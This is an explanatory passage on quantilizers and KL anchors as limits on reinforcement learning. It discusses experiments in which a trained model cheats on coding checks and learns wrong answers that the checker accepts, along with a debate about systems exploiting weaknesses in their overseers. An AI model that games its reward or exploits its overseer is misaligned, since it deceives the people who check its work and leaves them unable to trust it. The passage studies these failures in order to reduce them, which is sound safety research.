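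Removing bad examples from the anchor's training data may help more than tightening the restraint. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked examples, some of which contained cheating, and then applied reinforcement learning. When they removed the cheating examples beforehand, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78. Penalizing cheating during reinforcement learning also worked, and the effect carried over to other tasks, cutting the cheating rate on one set of programming problems from 38% to 15%. Both remedies require a way to recognize cheating.

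### How errors fare without an anchor

Dropping the anchor can also make an imitator's errors less common. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a model so small that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. It learned to multiply single digits, and its 64 questions each had 100 possible answers. For each question, the checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer.

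Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong, averaged over the questions. The ideal policy under a KL penalty would leave this share unchanged, because it multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor. A quantilizer that kept only accepted answers and chose among them in proportion to their original probabilities would also leave it unchanged.

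Li, Pandey and Chen trained the model without the penalty. The outcome depended on whether the checker accepted the same wrong answer on many questions or on only one:

| Where the checker accepted a given wrong answer | Wrong share of accepted answers after training | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On one question | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| On all 64 questions | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The model used the same parameters for every question, so training on one question affected its answers to the others. If the checker accepted "00" on only one question, training on the other 63 taught the model to avoid it, but if the checker accepted "00" everywhere, training on any question made that answer more likely. This dependence disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each question its own parameters.

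The increase to 16.0% was uncertain because the ten training runs varied widely and one had collapsed. But when the researchers made the model learn three times as fast, the wrong share rose in all ten runs, by about 60 percentage points on average.

A quantilizer handles such errors much more predictably than reinforcement learning without an anchor. It can't eliminate an error that scores as well as a correct answer, but it also can't make that error more common relative to the correct answer. Reinforcement learning without an anchor did better when most questions exposed the error and sometimes far worse when none did. A designer who doesn't know which errors the proxy rewards therefore has a reason to prefer the quantilizer. If the error is known and the proxy rarely rewards it, the anchor could be a disadvantage.

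These results come from a model with only about 100,000 parameters, and its errors were wrong products, so the results don't show how often a large model's harmful errors would be the kind that training removes.

### Anchors that reassure more than they restrain

An anchor can also do harm by giving designers false confidence. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) points out that one can describe a language model such as GPT-3 as a quantilizer, because it generates human-like text and its prompt selects a small part of that text. But q is then the probability that a human would have written the prompt, which is usually tiny, so the guarantee is very weak.

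Suppose people would begin one document in ten billion with a certain prompt. Giving the model that prompt can make a harmful text up to ten billion times as likely as among documents in general. A text that people would write once in a trillion documents could then make up 1% of the answers. The system would fit the definition of a quantilizer, and a human might have written any of its answers, but few designers would find a cap of ten billion reassuring.

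The same problem arises with a KL penalty that allows a 22,000-fold increase in an error, and with the budget that allowed the teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment to fall silent. Each system has an anchor, but whether it is useful protection depends on how far the system may depart from the imitator and how good the imitator is. A designer who reports only that the system stays close to human behaviour leaves out both of these facts.

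False confidence can cancel a real improvement. If a quantilizer does a thousandth as much harm per decision as a maximizer, but its designers trust it with a thousand times as many decisions, the total harm is the same. They may also monitor it less or put fewer limits on what it can access because they believe it is anchored.

### Whether competitive systems can stay anchored

In an online exchange about training AI systems safely, a researcher raised a different objection. The researcher thought that quantilizing, or otherwise staying close to an attempted imitation of a human, might help stop a system from exploiting weaknesses in its overseer, though such methods seemed tricky. But the researcher argued that developers would need to fix those weaknesses anyway, because searching over many actions for the one with the highest estimated value is a good algorithm that a system must be able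 to use to be competitive.

If this is right, an anchor can at best postpone the problem. Developers whose systems keep q large will lose business to competitors whose systems search harder, and those competitors will need a proxy that withstands strong optimization. Once such a proxy exists, there is little reason to quantilize.

Another participant replied that it matters who controls the search. An overseer can decide in each situation how many candidates to consider and can avoid generating those likely to trigger a flaw in the evaluation. A training process has to apply rules its designers chose in advance. With a quantilizer, the overseer would choose q case by case, selecting more strongly on familiar problems and little or not at all on unfamiliar ones. Imitator errors tend to be more common on unfamiliar problems, so this could reduce the damage they cause, but only if the overseer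 can tell which problems are unfamiliar.

The exchange also touched on the imitator's own errors. The researcher's preferred remedy was to build a more secure overseer by combining the work of many human-like assistants. The researcher had acknowledged elsewhere that this would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, not those introduced by the learning process. Someone who abandons quantilization for this approach therefore still has to deal with errors in a learned model of human behaviour.

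The competition objection is about which systems people will build, not which are safer. It is strongest where failures do little damage and a small advantage is valuable, and weaker where one bad decision could bankrupt the developer. Someone running a power grid may accept a less capable controller if it is much less likely to cause a blackout.

Comparing a quantilizer with a maximizer is of little use to an operator who would never have used a maximizer. Suppose a maximizer would cause a serious blackout in one decision out of ten, and a quantilizer in one out of 10,000. The quantilizer is a thousand times safer, but over 10,000 decisions it still has a 63% chance of causing at least one blackout. If trained staff would cause one blackout in ten million decisions, their chance over the same period is about 0.1%. An operator choosing between the quantilizer and the staff should keep the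 staff.
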